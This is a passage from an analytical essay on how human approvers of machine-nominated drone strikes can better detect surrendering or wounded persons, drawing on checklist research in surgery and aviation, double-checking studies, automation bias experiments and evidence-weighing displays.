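| Is he fighting or trying to escape? | Fighting, moving away, neither, cannot tell | A hostile act or an escape attempt ends the protection |
| Where are his hands and his weapon? | In hand, within reach, out of reach, none seen, cannot tell | Shows whether he could fight at once |
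| Is he signalling surrender? | Yes, no, cannot tell | Raised hands, a white cloth or a dropped weapon may express an intention to surrender |
| Does his movement suggest a disabling wound? | Yes, no, cannot tell | A person whom a wound has put out of action is protected |
| How long ago was the last clear view? | Seconds, filled in by the software | The other answers may be out of date |

The question about fighting comes first because, if the man is firing, the approver can skip the questions about surrender and wounds. The list then takes little time when friendly troops are under fire.

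Attempts to escape are harder to judge. A man dragging himself towards a ditch may be trying to get away, or he may be badly hurt and looking for cover. The approver should record only what he sees, for example that the man is crawling and has no weapon in his hands. The force's lawyers should decide in advance how to treat such cases.

They also need to decide what counts as surrender. In February 2007 the crew of a US Apache helicopter in Iraq reported that two men they had been attacking wanted to surrender. According to military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, a lawyer told the crew that the men could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them. The crew had already recognised the signal, so a checklist question about it would not have saved the men. Ukraine, by contrast, has published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender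 to a drone.

The list does not cover capture, so the approver also needs a map of friendly troops who may be holding the man.

### A man lying beside a rifle

Suppose a drone films a man lying face down at the edge of a field. His right hand is empty, a rifle lies half a metre from it, and his left arm is under his body. He does not move during the 20-second clip, and the last clear view is 6 seconds old.

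The approver records that the man is neither fighting nor moving away, that the rifle is within his reach, that one of his hands is hidden, and that there is no visible signal of surrender. To the question about a wound, the approver can only answer "cannot tell". The man may be unconscious or too badly hurt to defend himself, in which case attacking him is unlawful. He may be hiding from the drone or asleep, and a sleeping soldier is generally a lawful target. He may also be dead, which leaves no reason to fire.

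A badly designed list could push the approver towards the wrong decision here. If he has seen no surrender and no clear wound, he may feel that he has found no reason to refuse. "Cannot tell" should therefore block approval, as it would when he judges before seeing the label, and start a search for better evidence:

1. The software locks the approve control and replays the last footage in which the man moved. If he fell after an explosion and the rifle flew from his hand, a wound is likely. If he lay down as the drone approached and pulled the rifle in beside him, he is probably hiding.
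2. The approver asks for another angle, a closer view or a thermal image, and checks whether a ground unit can see the man.
3. If the picture is still unclear, he keeps watching for a set period, perhaps two minutes. If the man picks up the rifle and aims it, the approver changes his answer to "fighting" and can go on to approve the strike.
4. If nothing has changed when the period ends, he refuses the strike. The nomination goes onto a watch list, so that the drone can keep observing the man and the force does not lose track of him.

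The law does not clearly require the approver to refuse a strike when doubt remains at the end of the checklist. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether he is one, but Article 41 has no matching rule for doubt about whether a person is surrendering or wounded. Its phrase "should be recognized" does not specify how much doubt an attacker may accept. Refusing in every unclear case is therefore a policy choice, and it rules out some lawful strikes.

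The second look reduces both kinds of error. Suppose an approver sees 100 such men, of whom 40 are badly wounded and 60 are hiding or resting. If he approves every strike, he makes 40 misses, and if he refuses every strike, he makes 60 false refusals. If a second look correctly settles half the cases in each group, approving all the rest would produce 20 misses, and refusing them would produce 30 false refusals.

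### Tick boxes, marked images and hard stops

The simplest checklist is a row of tick boxes, which an approver would soon learn to click through without reading. If the software filled in the answers from its own detectors to save him effort, he would again be confirming the machine's output, and automation bias would affect every answer on the list.

An approver who has to mark the image will find it harder to answer without looking. He might click on each hand and on the weapon in the latest frame, and for the question about wounds mark on the timeline when the man last moved. If he can't find a hand, he has to record that it is hidden. In the earlier experiment with dialog boxes, people kept noticing text they had to interact with, which gives some reason to expect that marking would stay effective for longer than ticking boxes. An analyst could also compare the marks with the footage,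 and a planted test case would show whether the approver puts them in the right place. If marking took 15 seconds, a queue of 1,000 nominations would take a little over four extra hours.

A *hard stop* keeps the approve control locked until the approver meets a condition. If he only has to answer every question, he can unlock it fastest by answering carelessly. A stronger version also blocks approval after certain answers, such as "signalling surrender" or "cannot tell". This gives him a reason to avoid those answers, since "cannot tell" delays him by two minutes and "no" doesn't. A command could check whether approvers are doing this by replaying a sample of cases and planting test cases in which "cannot tell" is the right answer.

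Hard stops can change decisions, but they can also cause harm. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested prescribing software with a near-total block on ordering a risky pair of drugs. Doctors shown the block dropped the order in 57 percent of cases, compared with 13.5 percent in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. A strike screen would probably need an override for similar reasons, for example when a man has started firing but the software still treats an old answer as current. The software should record who used the override and why.

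The default determines what happens when the approver does nothing. Defaults can strongly influence even serious choices. In a 2003 experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 82 percent of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt out, but only 42 percent did when they had to opt in. On a strike screen that defaults to refusal, a nomination expires unless the approver completes the list. The answers can expire too, for example after 30 seconds, so that the approver must look again at the man's hands before a delayed weapon is released. This protects people when an approver is distracted or overloaded, but it does little to protect them from one who has got used to answering "no" five times a minute.

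### Canada's Authority Pathway

The best-documented checklist built into a weapon-release process comes from Canada. In January 2015, researchers from Defence Research and Development Canada tested a simulated drone control station with ten military personnel in two crews. One crew struck a target without considering the rules of engagement or the law of armed conflict. It also did not check for collateral damage beforehand or assess the damage afterwards. Participants suggested a shared screen showing which permissions the crew needed and which it already had.

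The agency developed the idea into the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement, a decision aid that takes a drone crew through ten steps. Once the crew find a potential target, they complete a checklist for positive identification. The crew commander validates it and asks a higher authority for permission to use force. The crew then estimate collateral damage while planning the attack, and the commander makes a second request, for permission to release the weapon. The higher authority can read the completed checklists, flag missing or inadequate items and send them back. The crew must keep the target in view throughout.

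A status board shows everyone which steps are complete, and under the original concept the weapon can't fire until it has received the necessary confirmations. The software also adapts the checklists to the mission, since supporting troops under fire involves different steps from attacking someone a drone has watched for hours.

The aid had a large trial in November 2018 at Autonomous Warrior, an exercise in Australia, as part of a system for controlling several uncrewed vehicles. Seven military experts observed an experienced operator and took turns operating the system in simulation. Four named the Canadian aid among the system's three main strengths. One comment was that "it doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission".

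These opinions suggest that the aid was usable and that the experts liked it, but they don't show that it led to better decisions. The exercise combined so many prototypes that the evaluators could not measure each one's effect separately. They did not report how often operators approved unlawful strikes with and without the aid. The earlier experiment on cognitive forcing suggested that how much people like a system can be a poor guide to how well they catch its errors.

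The hard stop also mainly enforces the order of steps and permissions. It can prevent a crew from firing before anyone has authorised the attack, but it cannot prevent a strike that everyone authorised without noticing the man's raised hands. The published descriptions do not list the questions on the identification checklist, so it is unclear whether any of them concern surrender or wounds. The designers warned that a crew used to automated cues might hesitate to identify an event when no cue appeared, and might depend on the system for their knowledge of procedure. It is unclear whether any Canadian unit uses the aid in operations.

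Other forces use lists for different parts of the decision. A 2009 US military instruction on collateral damage sets out five basic questions: whether the attacker can positively identify the target, who else is within range of the weapon, whether another weapon or method would do less harm, how many civilians the attack may hurt, and whether that harm would be excessive. None is about whether the target has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

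In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a stricter check called an "ethical governor", software that would withhold fire unless an attack satisfied coded rules drawn from the laws of war. The software would apply these rules itself, so it would not give a human approver a checklist.

### What happened in operating theatres

The most extensive evidence on safety checklists comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on eight hospitals in eight countries that introduced a 19-item list from the World Health Organization. Surgical teams went through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient left the room. For instance, they confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and discussed how much blood they expected the patient to lose.

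Deaths fell by almost half, and governments and hospitals quickly adopted the checklist. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals introduced their checklists.

| Outcome, before → after | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
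|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 3,733 → 3,955 | 109,341 → 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The checklists may still have saved lives, because the results are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. A fall of 0.06 percentage points would mean about 60 fewer deaths over three months. But the results rule out anything close to the earlier halving.

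The lower risk of Ontario's patients does not fully explain the difference. Many had minor operations and went home the same day, but even among those admitted to hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71 percent before the checklists to 1.58 percent after. The 2009 results were also weaker in richer countries. At the four hospitals there, complications fell clearly, but the fall in deaths from 0.9 to 0.6 percent was not statistically significant.

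Both studies compared periods before and after a change, so other improvements may have affected the results. Besides the checklist, each of the eight hospitals in the 2009 study had a local leader, support from management and a visit from the researchers, and learned where its existing practice was deficient. Teams also had to introduce themselves and hold briefings. The study therefore tested the whole programme and can't show how much the checklist contributed.

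Haynes and colleagues also measured whether staff carried out six of the safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Staff completed all six in 34 percent of operations before the programme and 57 percent afterwards. Even in this successful study, staff still missed at least one step for more than four patients in ten.

In Ontario, almost all the large community hospitals reported in 2013 that they used the checklist in 99 or 100 percent of operations. Typically, a member of the hospital's own staff judged whether the team had completed the list. The Hospitalist published comments by Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety, under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. In an article published by Longwoods, people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the Ontario study's methods and worried that its publication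 might harm patients.

If Ontario's teams often completed the form without properly doing the checks, the study is weak evidence of what the checks can achieve, but it realistically shows what can happen when an authority mandates a checklist and counts completed forms. A military command could likewise require a surrender checklist and report 100 percent completion even though its staff often didn't do the checks properly.

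Training and teamwork may explain part of the difference. Urbach and colleagues note that the only studies with results as strong as those from 2009 included team training or a wider safety system with several checklists. But 97 of their 101 hospitals introduced the list with a special intervention or educational programme, so some instruction is evidently not enough. A nurse has to feel able to stop a surgeon who starts cutting before the team has finished the list. A junior approver would need to know that his commander will back him if answering "cannot tell" delays a strike.

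Surgical checklists also have an advantage over those for strike confirmation. If a nurse finds that nobody has given the antibiotics, someone can give them. An approver who finds that a man's hands are hidden may have no way to see them, so his checklist can prevent a mistake only if he can wait or refuse.

### Answering without looking

Airline crews have used checklists for much longer than surgeons, and they sometimes answer an item without looking at what it refers to. Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener examined this problem in a 1990 report for NASA on cockpit checklists. They discussed several accidents, including Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, which crashed on take-off from Dallas–Fort Worth in August 1988, killing 14 of the 108 people on board. During the checklist, a crew member called "flaps" and the first officer gave the response for flaps set to 15 degrees, but the flaps, which help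 the wing lift the aircraft at low speed, were not extended.

A pilot who has seen the flaps in the right position on hundreds of flights may answer from memory, or glance at the lever and see what he expects. Degani and Wiener recommended that crews answer with the actual setting instead of a word such as "checked", and that they touch or point to the control as they do so. In the Dallas crash, the first officer stated the setting and was wrong, so stating it is not enough. Pointing at the lever would have made it harder for him to answer without looking at it.

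In a 2010 report, Key Dismukes and Ben Berman recorded 194 deviations from correct checklist use on the 60 airline flights they observed, or about three per flight. In some cases, pilots still answered checklist items without looking. Most such lapses cause no accident, so pilots, like approvers, get little warning that they have stopped checking.

A checklist item therefore needs to make people look, but more looking does not guarantee a better decision. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) studied this in hiring. Despite the title, it tested two kinds of instruction and two ways of displaying the system's ratings, not a checklist. The 93 participants, mostly students, chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that supposedly rated applicants with AI. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification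 and underrated one because it did not recognise that applicant's academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

One group received a warning that such systems make errors and an instruction to check all relevant information. Another learned that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. A control group received only basic instructions.

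On the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the control group. People who opened more of these pages also tended to choose better. But the warned group did not choose significantly more of the right applicants. They averaged 4.4 out of 5 on both jobs, while the control group averaged 4.1 on the first and 4.5 on the second. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. It may also be that people who opened more pages chose better because they were more careful in general. If so, getting others to open more pages would help less than the correlation suggests.

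People who saw the notice about responsibility did not reliably check more than the control group. This is a reason to doubt the common kind of checklist box that an approver ticks to confirm that he has reviewed the evidence and accepts responsibility. He can tick it without having looked at anything. The warned group also rated their own decisions significantly higher than the control group rated theirs, although their choices were no better. Completing a surrender checklist could give an approver the same unearned confidence.

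### The list as a shield

A serious objection to checklists for strikes is that, after a wrongful killing, an approver could produce five completed answers as proof that he did his job, and his commander could produce thousands as proof of human control. The approver may also start to think he has done his whole duty once he completes the list, a risk that doesn't arise without one. If the list has no question about a medic's red cross or a child behind the wall, he may feel less need to look for them.

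A checklist establishes what the approver had to look for. Without one, an approver who missed a man's raised hands can say that he was watching the road, and an investigator may find it hard to show that he should have noticed them. A checklist keeps his answer that he saw no signal of surrender alongside footage of the signal. It also exposes the command's decisions. If approvers keep recording that hands are hidden or images are old, their commanders can't later claim that nobody knew the screen was inadequate.

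The objection is convincing against plain tick boxes, because a row of ticks looks the same whether or not the approver examined the video. It is weaker when the approver marks a particular frame for each answer and an independent reviewer regularly compares the marks with the footage. The reviewer should check approvals that seemed to go well as well as those that led to complaints, because the people best placed to complain about a wrongful strike are often dead. Otherwise approvers may also learn that nobody reads their answers unless a strike goes wrong.

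## Confirmation by two people

A second approver can stop a strike before it happens, while a reviewer who compares an approver's answers with the footage afterwards can only improve later decisions. But the second approver can do this only by catching the first approver's mistake, and two people looking at the same screen often make the same mistakes.

### Three ways to involve a second person

In *blind parallel review*, two approvers judge the same nomination, and neither sees the other's answer until both have recorded one. In *sequential review*, one approver decides and passes the nomination to a colleague, who sees that decision and confirms or rejects it. In a *two-key* arrangement, both people must act within a few seconds of each other, as missile crews do when they turn their launch keys.

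| Arrangement | When the strike goes ahead | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Blind parallel review | Both have approved | A third approver, or nobody if one refusal is final |
| Sequential review | The second approver confirms the first approval | Usually the second approver, who is often senior |
| Two keys | Both act at the same moment | Nobody, because nothing happens if either holds back |

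The two-key arrangement mainly prevents one person from firing alone. Two approvers can still press their buttons together without either having looked at the target's hands.

Sequential review lets the second approver see newer footage, which might show a man who has since surrendered. But the second approver also knows what his colleague decided. Hiding the decision is not enough if the software forwards only approved nominations, because he can infer the approval from receiving the case. He would have to receive the refused nominations as well. In the earlier queue of 1,000, approver C refused 63, so this would add only about 7 percent to the second approver's work.

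With blind review, the force must decide in advance how to handle disagreement. Under the most protective rule, one refusal blocks the strike until better evidence arrives. Another option is to let a third person decide, as in the breast-screening arrangement that Chen and Howe studied. If the two approvers talk until they agree, the more senior or confident one may decide the outcome.

### How many mistakes a second approver catches

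Suppose each approver misses a share m of protected persons, and a strike needs both approvals. A protected person is then in danger only if both approvers miss him:

share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two approvers' errors. When ρ is 0, one approver missing a person doesn't change the chance that the other will miss the same person. When ρ is 1, they miss exactly the same people, so the formula reduces to m and the second approver adds nothing.

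If each approver misses 30 percent of protected people and their errors are independent, both miss 0.30² = 9 percent. If their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the correlation adds 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.70, or 10.5 percentage points, so both miss 19.5 percent. When one approver misses a protected person, the other then has a 65 percent chance of missing that person too.

The formula assumes that each approver is as careful as he would be alone. If each relaxes because the other is there, and his miss rate rises to 40 percent, the two together miss 28 percent at the same correlation, which is hardly better than one careful person. If ρ is above about 0.58, they do worse than one careful person.

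A second approver also refuses some lawful strikes that the first would have allowed. If each wrongly refuses 5 percent of lawful strikes and their errors are independent, at least one of them refuses 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8 percent. The table compares the rules, using the same ρ for both kinds of error.

| Rule | Protected persons approved | Lawful targets refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 30% | 5% |
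| Both must approve, independent errors | 9% | 9.8% |
| Both must approve, ρ = 0.5 | 19.5% | 7.4% |
| Both must approve, ρ = 0.5, each misses 40% | 28% | 7.4% |
| A third approver settles disagreements, independent errors | 21.6% | 0.7% |

In the queue of 1,000 nominations, requiring two independent approvals would cut the number of protected persons approved from 6 to about 2, but raise the number of lawful strikes refused from 49 to about 96. Letting a third approver settle disagreements reduces both kinds of error compared with a single approver. However, it spares fewer protected persons than requiring two approvals, because the third approver can overrule a correct refusal.

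Some of the gain from requiring two approvals comes from extra caution, which a force could also get by telling a single approver to refuse more readily. An approver with the same sensitivity as C who refused 7.4 percent of lawful targets would miss about 23.5 percent of protected persons. Two approvers with ρ = 0.5 refuse the same share of lawful targets and miss 19.5 percent of protected persons, so the second person's judgment lowers the miss rate by only about 4 percentage points. With independent errors, it lowers the rate by about 10 points.

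### Why two people miss the same man

Approvers' errors can be correlated even if they never communicate. Suppose the software has put a convincing but wrong label on half of the protected persons, and each approver misses 50 percent of these and 10 percent of the rest. Each then misses 30 percent overall. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same person in 9 percent of cases. Instead, both miss 25 percent of the first half and 1 percent of the second, or 13 percent overall. Seeing the same machine advice has produced a correlation of about 0.19 between their errors. A blurred image or a hidden hand would have a similar effect.

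Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) write that when two people double-check a medicine, the same noise, confusing drug label or bias towards confirming what they expect can mislead both, even if they check independently. Checking can also become a mindless routine in which each person relies on the other.

*Social loafing* is the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) write in *Lean back or lean in?* that it is stronger when nobody can identify or evaluate each person's contribution, when the work duplicates a colleague's, and when that colleague performs well. All three conditions could apply to a second approver who checks a competent colleague's decisions if nobody records what the second approver misses.

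*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Some worked alone and others had a partner on the monitoring task. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's results to count cross-checked the automation less often. Each found 25 percent fewer of its failures than people working alone, so the two partners together did no better than one person. When people with partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and the two together did better than one person.

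A drop of that size would be larger than the one in the arithmetic above. An approver who catches 70 percent of protected persons when working alone would catch 52.5 percent when working with a partner. At ρ = 0.5, both approvers would miss about 35 percent, compared with 30 percent for one careful approver working alone. Monitoring a simulated process differs from approving strikes, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that adding a person can make the result worse.

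Seeing a colleague's good work can also make people less careful over time. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

In their own experiment, 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot missed five defects. Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of these, while those who followed the robot found 3.3. The second group uncovered about as much of each board and spent about as long searching, so they may have looked with less attention. Response times would not reveal reduced attention in a strike approver either.

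### Two crew members and a faulty aid

Working with a partner did not reduce automation bias in an experiment reported in *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000). The experiment, detailed in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a simulated flight task like the one in Skitka's 1999 experiment. This time the automated aid failed to announce six events that needed a response and gave six wrong instructions.

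On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals. If one person follows an average of 3.25, each wrong instruction has a 54 percent chance of being followed. If two people made errors independently and both had to be fooled, a pair would have followed only 29 percent, or fewer than two of the six. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of that size.

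But the co-pilots had no vote, since only the pilot pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had to work through 75 multiplication problems while monitoring the same display. This is closer to having a busy colleague in the room than to blind parallel review. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on a colleague's presence, but it only weakly supports conclusions about two approvers who each record a judgment.

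The researchers also tried to make participants more careful. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help, and neither did telling participants that they must check. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after normal training, but did not help them notice unannounced events. Two trained approvers might therefore still overlook a surrender when the detector raises no alert.

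### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have the most experience with two-person checks, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2020). The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of those doses.

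Nurses almost always did a double check, but in 92.5 percent of cases the check was *primed*, meaning that one nurse told the other something that could influence her answer. Only 36 doses, or 1 percent, received an independent check. Where a double check was mandatory, it made no significant difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a check, but the true figure could be anywhere from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher.

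The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works. But it shows that a hospital can require double checks for years and still get few independent ones. An ethnographic study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, found that nurses used primed checks to satisfy a rule requiring two signatures, and calls the process "performative at best".

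For medicines that did not require a double-check, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower when nurses chose to do one. They may have paid more attention because they had a reason to check, or the nurses who chose to check may have been more careful in general.

Other evidence is also inconclusive. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only whether staff did the checks. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checking and 2.98 with single checking. Its researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

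The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which recommends independent double checks, objected to the conclusion of Koyama and her colleagues. Its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, argues that hospitals should continue to use such checks judiciously. This is reasonable, since most of the studies did not establish whether the checks were independent. But anyone who claims that a second signature makes patients safer should have to provide evidence, particularly as each check in Westbrook's hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes.

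*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews why nurses skip checks or do them badly. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague contribute, and junior nurses are sometimes reluctant to challenge senior ones. In one hospital, staff followed the policy at least 90 percent of the time for 11 of 15 steps. They skipped the independent check of dose calculations most often, completing it in fewer than a third of cases. This step required them to work out an answer for themselves.

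### Rules that already require two people

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is the best-known military precedent. US rules require at least two authorised people wherever someone could tamper with or use a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, the key switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both. A launch normally also needs a command from a second centre.

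The officers check only that an order is authentic, not whether the attack is justified, and the president can order it without anyone else's agreement. The rule is therefore a good model for preventing one person from firing without permission, but it helps little when everyone wrongly believes a nomination is lawful.

Drone crews also include at least two people, but they do different jobs. On a US Reaper, the pilot flies the aircraft and releases the weapon, while the sensor operator controls the camera and guides the missile with a laser. The pilot is usually an officer and the sensor operator an enlisted airman. They share a video feed and talk throughout, so the sensor operator may notice something the pilot has missed, but he does not give a separate, blind judgment.

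In February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada and video analysts in Florida watched the same convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. The analysts reported possible children, but the crew doubted this and described them to troops on the ground as adolescents. US helicopters then attacked the convoy and killed as many as 23 civilians. The analysts had no control that could stop the attack, and their warning reached the people deciding on it through the crew.

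A second crew member can still be useful. In *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, a thesis on Apache helicopters, Bakx (2010) argues that having two pilots gives the crew a form of "social redundancy" on battlefields where enemies may be hard to recognise.

A civilian rule in the European Union comes closer to double confirmation. Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as using face recognition to find someone in a crowd. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

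The word "separately" does not clearly prevent the second person from seeing the first answer. Under an explanatory recital, one of the two may be the system's operator, and automatically logging their separate verifications could be enough. Two people could therefore confirm the same wrong match a few seconds apart, and the log would show two verifications.

The requirement is not yet in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that amendments moved the date for this category of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The Act's exemption for military systems will still apply once the requirement is in force. A stadium may then need two people to verify a face match before it ejects a banned fan, but the Act will not require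 anyone to verify a match that an army uses to nominate a man for attack.

### What the second approver needs

The second approver should have some evidence that his colleague doesn't. He might watch from another angle or through a thermal camera, or judge the raw feed while his colleague also sees the label. If this lowered ρ, the correlation between their misses, from 0.5 to 0.2, the share of protected persons whom both miss would fall from 19.5 to 13.2 percent. Both must still answer the same question, because if one checks the man's identity and the other checks whether he is surrendering, only one person is looking for each kind of mistake.

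Each approver should record an answer before seeing the other's. Pharmacy Times (2003) likewise advises that two people calculate a dose separately and then compare results. The software should send every nomination to both approvers, hide each answer until both are recorded, and score each person separately on planted test cases. Cymek's results suggest that this individual scoring prevents loafing only if approvers know about it.

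Either approver must be able to stop the strike. If one person's refusal starts an argument while the other's approval goes through without comment, the two do not have equal power. A commander who overrules a refusal should have to sign for it and identify the evidence that changed the decision. A force might also ask one of the two to argue against the strike, but he would then not be giving his independent judgment.

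Rank is harder to keep out of a military decision. Pharmacy Times warns that people with authority or experience sway others more easily. Software can pair approvers at random, hide their names and ranks, and give a third approver both sets of reasons without showing who wrote them. In a small unit, people may still recognise a colleague's wording or know who is on shift. A commander who wants the final decision can make it after both approvers have recorded theirs, so that his opinion doesn't influence them.

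The command can also learn from how often the two approvers disagree, even without knowing who was right. With the error rates used here, blind approvers would disagree on about 100 of 1,000 nominations if their errors were independent, and on about 50 if ρ were 0.5. If the log shows only two or three disagreements, the approvers may be sharing answers or approving everything. Frequent disagreement is less informative, because two approvers who each refused 5 percent at random would also disagree on about 95 nominations.

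## Showing evidence against the strike

Two approvers who both expect to see a fighter can make the same mistake independently because of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence as support. Unlike automation bias, it can occur without a machine. An approver who judges the raw video before seeing the label may decide that a man is carrying a rifle, and then interpret everything the man does as the behaviour of someone with a rifle.

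Three designs are meant to show the approver evidence against the strike. A display can set out the evidence for and against each interpretation of the scene, or an automated critic can generate the case against the strike. A force can also assign people, known as a *red team*, to question the strike team's conclusions, ideally with authority to halt the strike.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

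*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) makes the best-developed argument for the first design. Miller imagines two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always gives you an answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. Most decision software works like Bluster, and Miller argues that this makes people fixate on one answer. He extends the criticism to software that delays its recommendation, because it still explains only its own answer.

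He calls the alternative *evaluative AI*. The software may rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which of the others to examine and makes the decision. On a strike screen, an approver could select "fighting", "surrendering", "wounded" or "civilian" and see what in the footage supports or contradicts that interpretation.

Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph. Those who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. Trainees who quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. So an approver may not need to start out neutral, as long as something makes him test his first impression.

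Miller intended evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the person has time to explore. That description fits a single planned strike but not a queue of a thousand nominations a day. He also concedes that people who ignore a machine's explanations may ignore its evidence too, and that his approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

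### How a display can weigh evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working display using a statistic called *weight of evidence*:

weight = ln(how often the feature appears if the interpretation is right ÷ how often it appears if the interpretation is wrong)

A positive weight supports the interpretation and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose a man walks slowly towards a drone with his arms raised and a rifle in one hand. The approver selects "surrendering", and the software uses these invented figures:

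| Feature | If surrendering | If not | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms above shoulders | 60% | 10% | +1.8 |
| Rifle in hand | 30% | 90% | −1.1 |
| Walking slowly towards the drone | 40% | 20% | +0.7 |

The weights add up to about 1.4, so the combined evidence is four times as likely if he is surrendering as if he is not. But if only one nominated man in 50 is surrendering, the odds that he is surrendering are only 4 to 49, a probability of about 8 percent. Refusing is still the right choice if killing a surrendering man is more than about 12 times as bad as sparing a fighter.

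Adding the weights also assumes that the features are independent. Men who surrender tend to raise their arms and walk slowly at the same time, so the display may count nearly the same evidence twice. The figures would also depend on footage of real surrenders, which is scarce.

### What the tests found

Le and colleagues asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. A model's predictions were wrong for half the houses. One group saw the prediction and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction.

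| Outcome | Prediction and its evidence | Same evidence, prediction hidden | Evidence on every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The full display greatly reduced agreement with wrong predictions and took no more time. But hiding the prediction reduced this agreement almost as much, so the evidence about the other prices did little to help people avoid the model's mistakes. It mainly helped them use the model when the model was right, because people who saw evidence without knowing which price it referred to often ignored it.

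Compared with an ordinary recommendation, the full display reduced agreement with wrong recommendations by about 21 percentage points and increased disagreement with correct ones by about 7. The benefit outweighs the harm when the model is wrong half the time. In the queue of 1,000 nominations, with 20 protected persons, shifts of the same size would lead approvers to spare about 4 more protected persons and refuse about 65 more lawful strikes.

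In a further experiment, 95 people explained their choices. Some who used the full display noticed when two prices had equally strong support, which an ordinary recommendation would have hidden. But for one house, the correct price was high while all the evidence pointed to a medium price and strongly against a high one. Everyone followed the evidence and got it wrong. An approver would face the same problem if the software mistook a crutch for a rifle, because it would then list "rifle in hand" as evidence against surrender.

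Estimating house prices is very different from judging aerial video. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool for a task closer to the approver's, diagnosing skin cancer from images. The tool shows the evidence in an image for and against different diagnoses. A military version would need a separate test, with trained approvers and footage whose correct interpretation the researchers know.

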